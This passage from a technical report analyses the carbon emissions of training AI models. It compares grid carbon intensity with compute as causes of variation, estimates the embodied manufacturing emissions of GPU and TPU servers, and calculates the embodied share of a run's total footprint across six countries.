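Comparing the extremes like this is crude, because one very large or very small model can stretch the range. With data on many models, it is better to compare the variance of log energy use with the variance of log carbon intensity. The variance of log emissions is the sum of these two variances plus twice the covariance of the two logarithms, which is positive if larger runs tend to take place on dirtier grids. The covariance can't be assigned to either factor alone, so unless it is zero, the grid has no single well-defined share of the variation.

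In a regression on the logarithms in *Hugging Carbon*, a 1% higher carbon intensity goes with 0.85% higher emissions, and 1% more computing with 0.83% higher emissions. These figures measure how strongly emissions respond to each factor, but not how much each factor varies between models, so they don't show which factor accounts for more of the difference in emissions. Emissions are calculated as electricity multiplied by carbon intensity, which implies that a 1% higher carbon intensity raises emissions by exactly 1% for the same electricity use. The 0.85% estimate is too imprecise to contradict this, with a standard error of 0.36. It isn't independent evidence for the formula either, because Wang and colleagues used the formula to calculate many of the emissions.

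They also attribute 7% of the uncertainty in their estimates to carbon intensity, 27% to hardware and data-centre efficiency, and 66% to the amount of computing. This split follows almost entirely from the errors they assumed for the three inputs, which were 10%, 20% and 30%. The squares of those numbers are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9, which gives shares of about 7%, 29% and 64%. The 7% therefore doesn't measure how much of the difference between models is due to the grid.

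### The "Counting Carbon" survey

In *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) made the first broad attempt to measure the variation. They sampled 500 papers published from 2012 to 2021 on five tasks, such as image classification and machine translation, and emailed the first authors to ask where, on what hardware and for how long they had trained their models. They obtained enough information on 95 models from 77 papers, about 15% of the sample. For each model, they multiplied the hardware's rated power by the total hours and by the carbon intensity of the local grid in the year of training. They had no PUE values, so the estimates leave out overheads.

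Coal, gas or oil was the main energy source for 73 of the surveyed models, and hydropower or nuclear for 22. Half of the models came from the United States. The average carbon intensity was 372 g/kWh, below the survey's global figure of 475 g/kWh. Some models trained on hydropower emitted about a hundredth as much as models that used similar amounts of energy from coal or gas. Models with better accuracy did not generally have higher emissions, although the two were somewhat linked in image classification.

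Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia name carbon intensity and training time as the main sources of variance, and find that the power of the hardware matters less. They did not calculate the share of each, but the ranges they report suggest that training time mattered most:

| Factor | Range in the survey | Difference in log10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the hardware | 180 to 300 watts | 0.2 |
| Average carbon intensity, by main energy source | 101 (hydropower) to 512 g/kWh (coal) | 0.7 |
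| Training time | 15 minutes to over 400,000 hours | 6.2 |

The averages in the middle row understate the spread between individual grids. The cleanest Canadian province in the survey was at 1.3 g/kWh, which is 2.6 orders of magnitude below the average for coal. That is still less than half of the difference in training time.

The survey is now mostly of historical interest. All 95 models together emitted about 253 tonnes, less than half of what the example run would emit on the average US grid. The survey's longest run took a little over 400,000 hours, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million. The largest runs have therefore greatly widened the range of electricity use, but the range of carbon intensities can't grow much, because a grid can hardly get dirtier than one that burns only coal.

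### Where the advice to train on clean grids comes from

In *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) presented an online calculator that estimates emissions from the GPU type, training time and location. They recommended choosing the data centre carefully because its location could change a run's direct emissions by a factor of 40, from 20 g/kWh on a renewable grid to 820 g/kWh on a fossil one. Their carbon intensities are out of date. For example, their figure for Paris, 105 g/kWh, is more than twice Ember's 2024 figure for France.

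They also acknowledged that their advice has limits, since privacy rules can keep medical or financial data from leaving a country. If most developers picked the same clean locations, the servers there would fill up and other work would have to run elsewhere, so the worldwide saving would be much smaller than a factor of 40.

Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) released *Carbontracker*, a program that measures power use during training and looks up the carbon intensity of the local grid as it changes. After one pass through the training data, it predicts the run's total energy use and emissions, so users can stop a run that would emit too much. In tests on medical imaging models, the energy predictions were off by 5 to 19%.

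Anthony and colleagues recommend moving training to low-carbon regions whenever possible. Training can run far from users because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. In their example, which uses 2016 average carbon intensities, a run in Estonia emitted 61 times as much as one in Sweden, but the model was so small that the move saved only about a kilogram. They point out that for very large models, even the difference between two low-carbon grids can matter. With the 2024 figures, choosing Sweden over France would save 10 tonnes for the example run and nearly 1,900 tonnes for a run the size of Grok 4.

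Later work has mostly made the advice more precise. Chen and colleagues turned it into a tool that ranks over 100 cloud regions before training starts. For a 100-hour job on eight A100s, their estimates run from 7.7 kg in Google's Montréal region to 272 kg in Amazon's Sydney region, a factor of 35. Carbon intensity accounts for a factor of 31 and PUE for the remaining 1.14. They also found that the share of renewable energy is a poor substitute for carbon intensity. Ranking regions by that share alone puts Stockholm first, where the job would emit 82% more than in Montréal. The renewable share also treats nuclear power like coal, so it ranks France too low. Their own score still gives the renewable share a weight of 40%, so their emission estimates are a better guide for anyone who only wants to minimise emissions.

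Which grid is cleanest can also change over time. *Context Is Not Free* compares Austria, Great Britain, Belgium and California at five-minute intervals through 2025, and finds that each had the lowest carbon intensity between 13% and 32% of the time. A chatbot request can go to whichever grid is cleanest at that moment, but a training run on thousands of GPUs can't easily move every few hours. These four grids also have fairly similar carbon intensities, whereas Poland's would rarely if ever fall below Sweden's.

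Large training runs on a clean grid are practical, and the Apertus models are an example. Training the first version took roughly 5 GWh, three times as much as the example run, and the new version added 1.1 GWh. Both figures assume 560 watts for each module of GPU and CPU and appear to leave out cooling. *Apertus 1.5* describes the hydropower that supplies Alps as carbon-free, which is true only of direct emissions. At Ember's life-cycle value of 24 g/kWh, the first version's 5 GWh would produce about 120 tonnes of emissions, compared with about 3,060 on the Polish grid.

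## Assigning hardware manufacturing emissions to a training run

The comparison between countries covers only emissions from electricity. On the Swedish grid, these come to just 56 tonnes for the example run, so emissions from making the hardware also matter there.

Estimating these embodied emissions requires knowing the emissions from making one server and the fraction of them to assign to one run. For comparable hardware, published studies differ by up to a factor of about two on the manufacturing emissions. They differ by more on the fraction, because it depends on how long the server will last and how much of that time it will spend working, which nobody knows when the run takes place.

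### Where the emissions arise

Most of the embodied emissions of an AI server come from chip factories. A factory builds chips on a thin disc of silicon in hundreds of steps, and its machines and clean rooms use electricity around the clock. It also uses fluorinated gases to etch patterns into the silicon and to clean the equipment. Some of the gas escapes unless the factory destroys it first, and one tonne can cause as much warming as thousands of tonnes of CO2. Two factories on the same grid can therefore have quite different emissions per chip, depending on how much of the gas they destroy.

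Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, assess Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for its own AI work. They cite a figure from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, that about half of its emissions come from purchased electricity. They calculate that if this proportion holds for all TPU manufacturing, running the factories on 90% carbon-free electricity would cut manufacturing emissions by 47%. The other half, from gases, materials and other sources, would remain.

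An AI server has high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the GPU, and ordinary memory modules for its CPUs. Together they account for about 38% of the emissions from manufacturing Google's machines. Circuit boards, copper heat sinks, power supplies, the case and final assembly add the rest.

Nearly all of this manufacturing takes place in Asia, according to *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French environment agency ADEME. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025), a study of Nvidia's A100, uses Taiwan's electricity mix for the GPU chip and assumes final assembly in Shenzhen, China. Schneider and colleagues give each component the electricity mix of the country that produces it, because the processors and the memory come from different countries. A GPU's embodied emissions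 would therefore fall if Taiwan's grid became cleaner, but they do not depend on the grid of the country where it is used, such as France or Poland.

Delivery is the main part of a GPU's embodied emissions that depends on its destination. Falk and colleagues assume the cards travel by air and attribute 12% of the A100's embodied emissions to distribution. Flying a card to Warsaw instead of Paris changes the distance only slightly, so it changes the card's embodied emissions by a percent or two.

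### The allocation formula

The usual formula for a run's share of the embodied emissions is:

**assigned embodied emissions = embodied emissions per GPU × GPU-hours used ÷ (lifetime × utilisation)**

Each GPU's embodied emissions include a share of those from the rest of the server. Lifetime is the number of hours between installation and retirement. Utilisation is the fraction of those hours in which the GPU is running a job, regardless of how heavily the job loads it. Lifetime multiplied by utilisation gives the useful GPU-hours that one GPU provides before retirement.

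*Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (Attieh, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to study translation models. It also compares running a job on one GPU with spreading it over four. The job finished sooner on four GPUs, but not by enough to offset the embodied emissions of the extra GPUs. A job on four GPUs has to finish four times as fast to use no more GPU-hours, which rarely happens.

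Some estimates leave out utilisation. *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023), which predicts the footprint of language models, divides embodied emissions by the hardware's lifetime alone, as if the hardware were busy throughout that lifetime. If everyone who used a cluster with 60% utilisation did the same, 40% of its embodied emissions would not be counted in anyone's footprint.

Idle time also affects electricity use. López-Rauhut and colleagues assume 60% utilisation when they assign embodied emissions to Moshi, but they count no electricity for idle servers because they assume other customers were using them. Strictly, these two assumptions are inconsistent. Falk and colleagues estimate that an A100 draws 400 watts in use and 85 watts when idle. At 60% utilisation, each hour of work comes with 40 minutes of idling, which would add about 14% to the GPU's electricity use. The example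 run's 1.6 GWh doesn't include this idle electricity.

The formula divides up manufacturing emissions that have already occurred, so cancelling a training run would not undo them. Cancelling it would free GPU-hours for other users, which might eventually lead the operator to buy fewer GPUs. The embodied emissions assigned to a run are therefore a share of a past total rather than an estimate of the emissions the run causes.

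### Working it out for an eight-GPU server

For Moshi's servers, a model called the DGX H100, López-Rauhut and colleagues take the emission factor for the GPU from ADEME and those for the other parts from Boavizta, an open database of the environmental impacts of computer equipment. Multiplying the factors by the number of parts gives the total for one server:

| Component | Number | kg each | kg per server | Share |
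|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | 8 | 270 | 2,160 | 40% |
| Memory module, 64 GB | 32 | 58.1 | 1,859 | 34% |
| Solid-state drive, 3.84 TB | 8 | 72.3 | 578 | 11% |
| Power supply | 6 | 72.9 | 437 | 8% |
| Case | 1 | 150 | 150 | 3% |
| CPU | 2 | 46.7 | 93 | 2% |
| Solid-state drive, 1.92 TB | 2 | 39.3 | 79 | 1% |
| Motherboard | 1 | 66.1 | 66 | 1% |
| Assembly | 1 | 6.7 | 7 | under 1% |
| **Total** | | | **about 5,430** | |

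This is 679 kg per GPU, of which the GPU itself accounts for 270 kg. Counting only the GPUs would leave out 60% of the server's embodied emissions.

The manufacturing emissions of memory depend mainly on the area of silicon. A 64 GB module at 2.66 GB per square centimetre contains about 24 square centimetres of silicon. At 2.2 kg of emissions per square centimetre, the silicon accounts for 53 kg, and the rest of the module adds 5 kg. Making one module emits about a fifth as much as making a GPU, but the server has four modules for every GPU.

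López-Rauhut and colleagues assume a four-year lifetime, or 35,040 hours. At 60% utilisation, each GPU provides 21,024 useful hours. Dividing 679 kg by those hours gives about 32 g per GPU-hour, so the example run's 1 million GPU-hours account for about 32 tonnes of embodied emissions.

The total leaves out the fans, the network cards, the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs to each other, and disposal. These omissions make the total too low, but the 270 kg for the GPU may well be too high.

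### Why figures for one GPU differ

Falk and colleagues took an A100 apart, dissolved the packaging of some of its chips in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside, then ground up the components and analysed which elements they contained. They estimate the A100's emissions at 128 kg up to the factory gate and 141 kg with delivery and disposal. The processor and its memory account for 82% of the factory-gate figure.

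Before this, researchers had little data. The 2023 estimate of BLOOM's footprint used 150 kg per A100. Schneider and colleagues point out that the original source had called this figure an "arbitrary carbon footprint value", though it turned out to be close to the measured one.

NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg for a baseboard with eight H100 GPUs, or 164 kg per GPU. High-bandwidth memory accounts for 42% of the total, processors and other integrated circuits for 25%, and cooling parts for 18%. The total includes the NVSwitch chips, which López-Rauhut and colleagues leave out, but excludes delivery to the customer, disposal and the rest of the server.

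The H100 figure is 36 kg above the A100's factory-gate figure. Falk and colleagues think the H100's larger memory is too small a difference to explain this gap, and suspect it comes from the databases behind the two estimates. But NVIDIA's own figures work out to about 0.85 kg per gigabyte of memory, so the 40 GB the H100 has over the A100 that Falk's team dismantled would add 34 kg, nearly the whole gap. This agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two estimates also differ on other parts. Cooling, for example, contributes about 29 kg per GPU in NVIDIA's estimate and 5 kg in the team's.

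The 270 kg that López-Rauhut and colleagues use for an H100 is harder to explain. *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, ADEME's English presentation of its study, reports 60 to 150 kg for eight graphics cards, which do not include the H100. The 270 kg probably comes from the study's model for estimating the impacts of other cards. It looks high for an H100 alone, because one of the eight cards, the GH200, combines an H100 chip with a CPU and still falls within the reported range, although its figure excludes the cooling system.

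The lowest figure comes from counting only the processor's silicon. Faiz and colleagues multiply an area of 814 square millimetres for the H100 by 1.8 kg per square centimetre, which gives about 15 kg. This is less than a tenth of NVIDIA's figure because it excludes the memory, the heat sink and everything else on the board.

| Source | Hardware | kg per GPU | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
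| Faiz and colleagues | H100 | 15 | Processor silicon |
| ADEME | Eight graphics cards | 60–150 | Card, including delivery and disposal |
| Falk and colleagues | A100, 40 GB | 128 | Card, up to the factory gate |
| Falk and colleagues | A100, 40 GB | 141 | Card, including delivery and disposal |
| NVIDIA | H100 | 164 | One eighth of the baseboard, up to the factory gate |
| López-Rauhut and colleagues | H100 | 270 | Card, figure credited to ADEME |

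None of these figures is enough on its own to assess a training run. Lees-Perasso and colleagues warn that an assessment of training must also include the motherboards, racks, network, cooling and building, which their study of graphics cards excludes.

The choice between the two main H100 figures matters less once the total includes the rest of the server. Replacing 270 kg with 164 kg lowers the total from 679 to 573 kg per GPU, and the example run's embodied emissions from 32 to 27 tonnes. The figure for the rest of the server is no more certain than the H100 figures. Schneider and colleagues cite a review of six published server assessments whose results range from 423 to 15,593 kg.

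### Google's TPUs

Google's study covers more than most of the GPU studies and uses the company's own manufacturing data. The researchers listed every component, took some machines apart to fill gaps, and modelled the chip factories with software from imec, a Belgian semiconductor research centre. NVIDIA uses the public version of the same software, so the two companies' estimates are not fully independent.

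The results below are in kilograms per TPU. The host is the ordinary server that controls the TPUs, and the figures for the TPU and host include transport.

| TPU | Production year | TPU | Share of host | Share of data centre construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 2020 | 208 | 119 | 59 | 386 |
| v4 | 2020 | 366 | 210 | 117 | 693 |
| v5e | 2023 | 238 | 106 | 59 | 402 |
| v5p | 2023 | 585 | 299 | 218 | 1,101 |
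| v6e | 2024 | 323 | 260 | 109 | 692 |

The v5p, which Google designed for training large models, is the closest counterpart to the H100. Excluding construction, its manufacturing emissions are about 880 kg, roughly 30% more than the 679 kg for an H100 and its share of a DGX server. This may be partly because four v5p chips share a host, while eight H100s share a server.

Manufacturing a v5e machine with eight TPUs causes 2,277 kg of emissions, and transport adds 471 kg, or 17% of the two combined. Most of the electronics cross the Pacific by air. NVIDIA's assessment puts transport at 0.4% because it counts emissions only up to the factory gate.

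Manufacturing emissions nearly doubled between the v5e and the v6e. Schneider and colleagues attribute this mainly to the host, whose memory grew from 512 to 1,536 GB. Updating an old estimate to account only for the new accelerator chip would therefore miss most of the increase.

### Newer chips

Embodied emissions per GPU are rising, mostly because of memory. NVIDIA reports 2,274 kg for a baseboard with eight B200s, the generation after the H100. That is about 284 kg per GPU, 73% more than for the H100. Each B200 has 180 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB in the H100, and memory now accounts for 49% of the board's emissions.

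The B200 is also faster, with a rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format in training, 2.25 times the H100's. A job that takes 1 million H100 GPU-hours would need about 440,000 on B200s if it achieved the full speed-up. NVIDIA accordingly reports that embodied emissions per exaflop (a billion billion calculations) fell from 0.66 g to 0.50 g. Emissions per GPU-hour still rise from one generation to the next, so the 32 g calculated here does not apply to runs on newer chips.

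Per-exaflop figures from different companies are not comparable either. Schneider and colleagues give 38 g for the v6e, about 76 times NVIDIA's figure for the B200. Google counts the calculations its chips actually performed, which for the v6e is roughly a tenth of what they could do at full speed. NVIDIA's figures correspond to about four years of non-stop work at the rated speed, which no real cluster achieves. Google's total also includes the host, transport and the building.

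Later generations may not keep improving in this way. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of doubling the computing units and memory in a GPU made of several smaller chips. Placing the additional chips side by side raised embodied emissions by 141%, while stacking them raised them by 89%. Emissions per computing unit were therefore about 20% higher than the original in the side-by-side design and about 5% lower in the stacked one. Making GPUs bigger does little or nothing to reduce embodied emissions per calculation unless each unit also becomes faster or cleaner to make.

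### Lifetime and utilisation

For the same DGX server, the assumptions about lifetime and utilisation can change the result by a factor of eight. The table gives the embodied emissions in grams per GPU-hour, which are also the example run's total in tonnes:

| Lifetime | 40% utilisation | 60% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 65 | 43 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 years | 48 | **32** | 23 | 19 |
| 6 years | 32 | 22 | 15 | 13 |
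| 10 years | 19 | 13 | 9 | 8 |

Published studies use values from across this table. Falk and colleagues assume a three-year hardware lifetime with 100% of use for training, because they consider a cluster that only trains models. Lees-Perasso and colleagues also assume three years, but with only 65% of use for training. Google uses six years. Léobet and colleagues use ten years for the Jean Zay supercomputer, a figure that involves reusing GPUs and memory.

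The assumed lifetime and utilisation can outweigh differences in the hardware figures. The earlier estimate for BLOOM was based on 150 kg per GPU, a six-year lifetime and 85% utilisation, which gave 3.64 tonnes for the GPUs. Falk and colleagues assumed a slightly lower 141 kg per GPU but got 5.8 tonnes, because a GPU that lasts three years provides far fewer useful hours, even at full utilisation. With the BLOOM lifetime and utilisation, both estimates come to about 3 g per GPU-hour.

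Utilisation probably also explains much of the low figure for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues use 13 g per GPU-hour over four years, compared with 32 g here, and mention no correction for idle time. If they made none, their figure corresponds to about 455 kg per GPU, and assuming 60% utilisation would raise the hourly figure to 22 g. The rest of the gap comes from their lower hardware estimate, which they describe as a rough approximation.

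Three years seems short for an average service life. Lees-Perasso and colleagues note that A100s, on sale since 2020, are still in use, though newer generations are replacing them. Ten years seems long for a commercial operator, who has a strong reason to replace old GPUs when new ones do several times as much work with the same electricity and floor space. A public supercomputing centre may have less money for replacements and more users who can manage with older machines. Four to six years is a reasonable range for a commercial cluster whose operator has published no figure.

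A utilisation of 60% is a cautious value for a shared cluster. A company that reserves thousands of GPUs for one large run after another could reach a much higher figure. But the best cases in the table, which combine long lifetimes with high utilisation, may be hard to reach. Falk and colleagues point out that constant heavy use heats the chips and can wear them out sooner, so raising utilisation may shorten their lifetime. Leaving GPUs idle between jobs may not help much, since training still pushes them to their thermal limits.

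A company's annual emissions report can't replace this calculation. Under the usual corporate rules, Google counts all the emissions from making a server in the year it buys the server, whereas a life-cycle assessment spreads them over six years. Hardware manufacturing made up about 32% of Google's reported emissions in 2023, but roughly 25% of the life-cycle emissions of its AI hardware after credit for clean electricity purchases. Schneider and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this difference in timing. A company that is expanding quickly will report high manufacturing emissions even if it uses each server heavily for many years.

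### Buildings, storage and cooling

The 32 tonnes cover only the servers. Google's figures allow a rough estimate for the building, including its cooling and power systems. The company spreads construction emissions over 20 years and divides them among machines by electricity use. For all five TPUs, this works out at about 7.6 g per kilowatt-hour used by the machine. The example run's computing equipment uses 1.28 GWh, so its share of the building would be about 10 tonnes, raising the total from 32 to 42 tonnes.

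The construction figure is less certain than the rest because it applies one company's average to any data centre. Construction emissions are also among the few embodied emissions that can vary with the site, since concrete and steel often come from nearby. They would be somewhat lower in a country with cleaner cement plants, but the total is only 10 tonnes, so the effect is small compared with the differences in electricity emissions between countries.

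Manufacturing separate storage servers and network switches would add more emissions. López-Rauhut and colleagues count the electricity this equipment uses but not its manufacture, and Google leaves it out altogether. Léobet and colleagues count storage, power and cooling equipment as well as the computing servers. Their figure for the computing servers alone is lower than the DGX calculation, at 2,056 kg for a server with four H100s. That is 514 kg per GPU, made up of NVIDIA's 164 kg for the GPU and 350 kg for its share of the server. With the four-year life and 60% utilization assumed above, this would give 24 g per GPU-hour instead of 32 g.

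They also add refrigerant leaks from the cooling system and diesel for the emergency generators. The H100 section of Jean Zay loses 14 kg of refrigerant a year, and each kilogram has the same warming effect as 1,430 kg of CO2. They put the leaks at 15 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, but multiplying the two numbers gives 20. The diesel adds 2.8 tonnes. Manufacturing the section's computing servers comes to 74.8 tonnes a year when spread over ten years, so leaks of 20 tonnes are equivalent to about a quarter of the manufacturing emissions.

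Emissions from refrigerant leaks and diesel generators are strictly operational rather than embodied, because they occur while the data centre is running. An analyst can include them in either category as long as they are counted only once. Unlike the emissions from making chips, they depend on the site. A data centre that cools its servers with lake water or outside air may need little refrigerant, and one on a reliable grid rarely runs its generators except for tests.

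## Calculating the embodied share at each location

The example run's share of the emissions from making the servers is 32 tonnes, wherever the run takes place. Generating the 1.6 GWh of electricity it uses emits from 56 tonnes in Sweden to 979 tonnes in Poland. The embodied share is the 32 tonnes divided by the total from manufacturing and electricity, which gives 36% in Sweden and 3% in Poland.

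### The formula and the break-even carbon intensity

With M for embodied emissions in tonnes, E for electricity in gigawatt-hours and C for carbon intensity in g/kWh, the calculation is

**embodied share = M ÷ (M + E × C)**

Dividing the top and bottom by E simplifies this. M ÷ E is an amount of emissions per unit of electricity, so it has the same unit as carbon intensity: one tonne per gigawatt-hour is one gram per kilowatt-hour. Calling it B gives

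**embodied share = B ÷ (B + C), where B = M ÷ E**

B is the break-even carbon intensity: when C equals B, manufacturing and electricity emit the same amount, so the embodied share is 50%. For the example run, B is 32 ÷ 1.6 = 20 g/kWh. The share falls to a third when C is twice B, and to a tenth when C is nine times B. France's carbon intensity of 41 g/kWh is about twice B, so manufacturing causes about a third of the footprint there.

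The break-even carbon intensity is this report's own aid, not a standard measure. None of the studies compared below reports one, but all of them include the numbers needed to calculate it. It doesn't depend on the length of the run, because M and E both grow in proportion to GPU-hours. For a single GPU-hour, dividing 32 g by 1.6 kWh also gives 20 g/kWh.

*Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) calculates how long a server must run before its electricity has caused as many emissions as its manufacture. In regions with very clean electricity, this takes the study's server close to 15 years, or more than 20 with a larger solid-state drive. This crossover time equals the server's lifetime × B ÷ C. With a four-year lifetime, the example run's servers reach it in 2.3 years in Sweden and about seven weeks in Poland. AI servers reach it sooner mainly because they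 draw so much power.

Some papers report the ratio of embodied to operational emissions instead of the embodied share of the total. Richart and colleagues put the embodied emissions of the Swiss cluster Kuma at 23 g per GPU-hour and its operational emissions at about 40 to 500 g, depending on the grid. They conclude that embodied emissions are between 10% and 60% of operational emissions. At 40 g the ratio is 58%, but the embodied share is 23 ÷ 63, or 37%. At 500 g both measures are below 5%, so their lower bound of 10% is too high. The two measures nearly agree on dirty grids but diverge on clean ones, where the ratio, unlike the share, can exceed 100%.

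### The example run in six countries

Adding 32 tonnes to the operational emissions in each country gives these totals, with Ember's carbon intensities for 2024:

| Country | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Operational (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) | Embodied share | Total relative to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 35 | 56 | 88 | 36% | 1.0 |
| France | 41 | 66 | 98 | 33% | 1.1 |
| United States | 384 | 614 | 646 | 5% | 7.3 |
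| Australia | 554 | 886 | 918 | 3.5% | 10.4 |
| China | 555 | 888 | 920 | 3.5% | 10.5 |
| Poland | 612 | 979 | 1,011 | 3% | 11.5 |

Poland's operational emissions are 17.5 times Sweden's, but its total is only 11.5 times as high, because the same 32 tonnes of embodied emissions add more than half to the Swedish figure and hardly change the Polish one. Moving the run from Poland to Sweden still saves 923 tonnes. A comparison that covers only electricity, like the one López-Rauhut and colleagues make for Moshi in the same six countries, therefore gives the correct saving in tonnes but overstates the ratio between the two countries' totals.

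The low shares in the table are much more certain than the high ones. A small percentage error in B or C changes the share by about that error multiplied by share × (1 − share), so the effect is largest when the share is 50%. A 10% error changes France's share by about two percentage points and Poland's by 0.3.

The errors in B can be far larger than 10%. M for this run could be between 8 and 65 tonnes, depending on the assumed lifetime and utilisation of the servers. The embodied share would then be 11% to 50% in France, but only 1% to 6% in Poland. Including the 10 tonnes for the data centre building would raise the French share from 33% to 39% and the Polish one from 3% to 4%. Manufacturing is a small part of the footprint on a coal-heavy grid under any of these assumptions, but the French share of a third is a central estimate in a wide range.

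Electricity in all six countries has a carbon intensity above the break-even of 20 g/kWh, so it remains the larger part of the footprint even in Sweden. Bahi and colleagues write that embodied emissions can exceed operational ones for systems that run at high utilisation on renewable energy. With typical life-cycle values for each source, the example run's embodied share would be 63% on wind power, 45% on hydropower and 29% on solar, so the claim holds only for wind. High utilisation makes the claim less likely to hold, because it spreads the manufacturing emissions over more working hours. If the servers were busy 100% of the time instead of 60%, the break-even B would fall from 20 to 12 g/kWh, and manufacturing emissions would only just match those from electricity on wind power.

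### Why a direct electricity factor inflates the share

The French share depends heavily on which published carbon intensity goes into the formula. RTE's *Bilan électrique 2024* (2025), the grid operator's annual review, gives a direct and a life-cycle value for French generation:

| Carbon intensity used for France, 2024 | g/kWh | Operational (tonnes) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, direct | 21.7 | 35 | 48% |
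| RTE, life-cycle | 30.2 | 48 | 40% |
| Ember, life-cycle | 41 | 66 | 33% |

The 48% comes from counting the two parts of the footprint by different rules. The hardware figure includes emissions from mines and factories, but the direct electricity factor leaves out emissions from the mines and factories that supply the power plants. For the example run, this omits 14 tonnes of electricity emissions while keeping all 32 tonnes for the hardware, which raises the hardware share from 40% to 48%.

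The omitted emissions are similar in kind to those from making a GPU. According to RTE's *BE 2025*, life-cycle emissions from French electricity generation exceeded direct emissions by 4.8 million tonnes in 2025. More than half of the difference, 2.6 million tonnes, came from wind, solar and hydropower, mostly from making and installing the equipment and building dams.

With the direct value for 2025, 19.6 g/kWh, the example run's embodied share would be 51%, and manufacturing would appear to be the larger part of the footprint. The life-cycle value for the same year, 29.0 g/kWh, gives 41%. On dirtier grids, the choice of factor hardly changes the share. For the hypothetical grid with 60% coal, 20% gas and 20% wind, the share is 3.6% with a direct factor and 3.0% with a life-cycle factor.

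The 40% and 33% in the table differ because Ember uses higher life-cycle factors for some sources. Both estimates are consistent, and 33% is better for comparing France with other countries.

### How break-even values compare across studies

B can be worked out for any study that reports embodied emissions and electricity use, even if it covers a different model on a different grid. The last two columns use Ember's carbon intensities for 2024 and assume that the same run could take place in each country:

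| Study and what it covers | Embodied g per GPU-hour | kWh per GPU-hour | B (g/kWh) | Embodied share in France | Poland's total relative to Sweden's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues, Olmo 3 final runs | 13 | 1.31 | 10 | 19% | 13.9 |
| Léobet and colleagues, Lucie 7B | 17 | 0.90 | 19 | 32% | 11.7 |
| Richart and colleagues, Kuma | 23 | 1.19 | 19 | 32% | 11.6 |
| López-Rauhut and colleagues, Moshi | 32 | 1.60 | 20 | 33% | 11.5 |
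| *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, GPT-4 | 58 | 0.58 | 100 | 71% | 5.3 |

On the French grid, the embodied share ranges from 19% to 71%, depending on B. A higher B also reduces the relative benefit of a clean grid, because location affects a smaller part of the footprint. Even with the highest B in the table, the Polish total is more than five times the Swedish one.

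The lowest value comes from Olmo 3, for which Morrison and colleagues use 13 g per GPU-hour for manufacturing. The final training runs for all the Olmo 3 models took 1.485 million GPU-hours and used 1,947 MWh, or 1.31 kWh per GPU-hour, which gives a B of 10. If every GPU had drawn its full rated 700 watts, their factors of 1.74 for other computing equipment and 1.2 for PUE would give 1.46 kWh per GPU-hour and a B of 9. The cluster is in Texas and its electricity has a carbon intensity of 332 g/kWh, so manufacturing made up about 3% of the final runs' footprint.

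B also varies between the stages of one project. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, in which the model improved by attempting problems and receiving scores for its answers, used two groups of GPUs. Those generating answers drew about 600 watts each. Those updating the model drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for answers. By the same method, B is about 10 for the generating GPUs and 28 to 48 for the updating ones. The range for the updating GPUs is probably too high, since the factor of 1.74 assumes that the rest of a server draws less power whenever its GPUs do. B is still higher for these GPUs, because a waiting GPU uses less electricity but adds embodied emissions at the full rate.

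The whole Olmo 3 project, including experiments and the generation of training data, produced 172 tonnes of embodied emissions and used 12.3 GWh, which gives a B of 14. Data generation accounts for most of the increase. It ran on AMD chips that each contain two processors. Morrison and colleagues treat each processor as a separate GPU with an average power of 200 watts, and their total implies that they assigned it 13 g of embodied emissions per hour. B for data generation is therefore about 31.

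Three of the studies have a B of 19 or 20, but their underlying figures and assumptions differ. Léobet and colleagues' figure for embodied emissions per GPU-hour is about half of Moshi's, and their figure for electricity use is little more than half, so the two differences nearly cancel out. Kuma's 23 g per GPU-hour is based on six years of continuous use. It also covers storage, networking and spare parts, and corresponds to about 1,210 kg for each GPU. With the example run's four years and 60% utilisation, the same hardware would come to 58 g per GPU-hour and a B of 48, raising the French share from 32% to 54%.

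At the other end, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimates 3,300 tonnes of embodied emissions and 32.8 GWh for GPT-4. Two of the paper's assumptions raise B. It assumes that OpenAI trained the model on A100s, which draw less power than H100s, and that each server held only four GPUs, so each GPU accounts for a larger share of the emissions from making the rest of the server.

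The value of 100 also helps to explain the paper's results for other models, whose embodied shares range from 12% to 58%. It attributes the variation mostly to the carbon intensity of the countries where developers trained them. Solving the formula for carbon intensity gives

**C = B × (1 − share) ÷ share**

If B is 100, the embodied share is 12% on a grid at 733 g/kWh and 58% on a grid at 72 g/kWh. National grids differ by at least that much, so differences in the carbon intensity of electricity could produce the whole range of shares on their own.

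### What a high share means

The embodied share can rise while embodied emissions stay the same. If a developer moves the example run from Poland to Sweden, embodied emissions stay at 32 tonnes and total emissions fall by 91%. The share rises from 3% to 36% only because the electricity emissions shrink. A developer who tried to minimise the share would therefore choose Poland, where the run's total emissions are the highest of the six countries.

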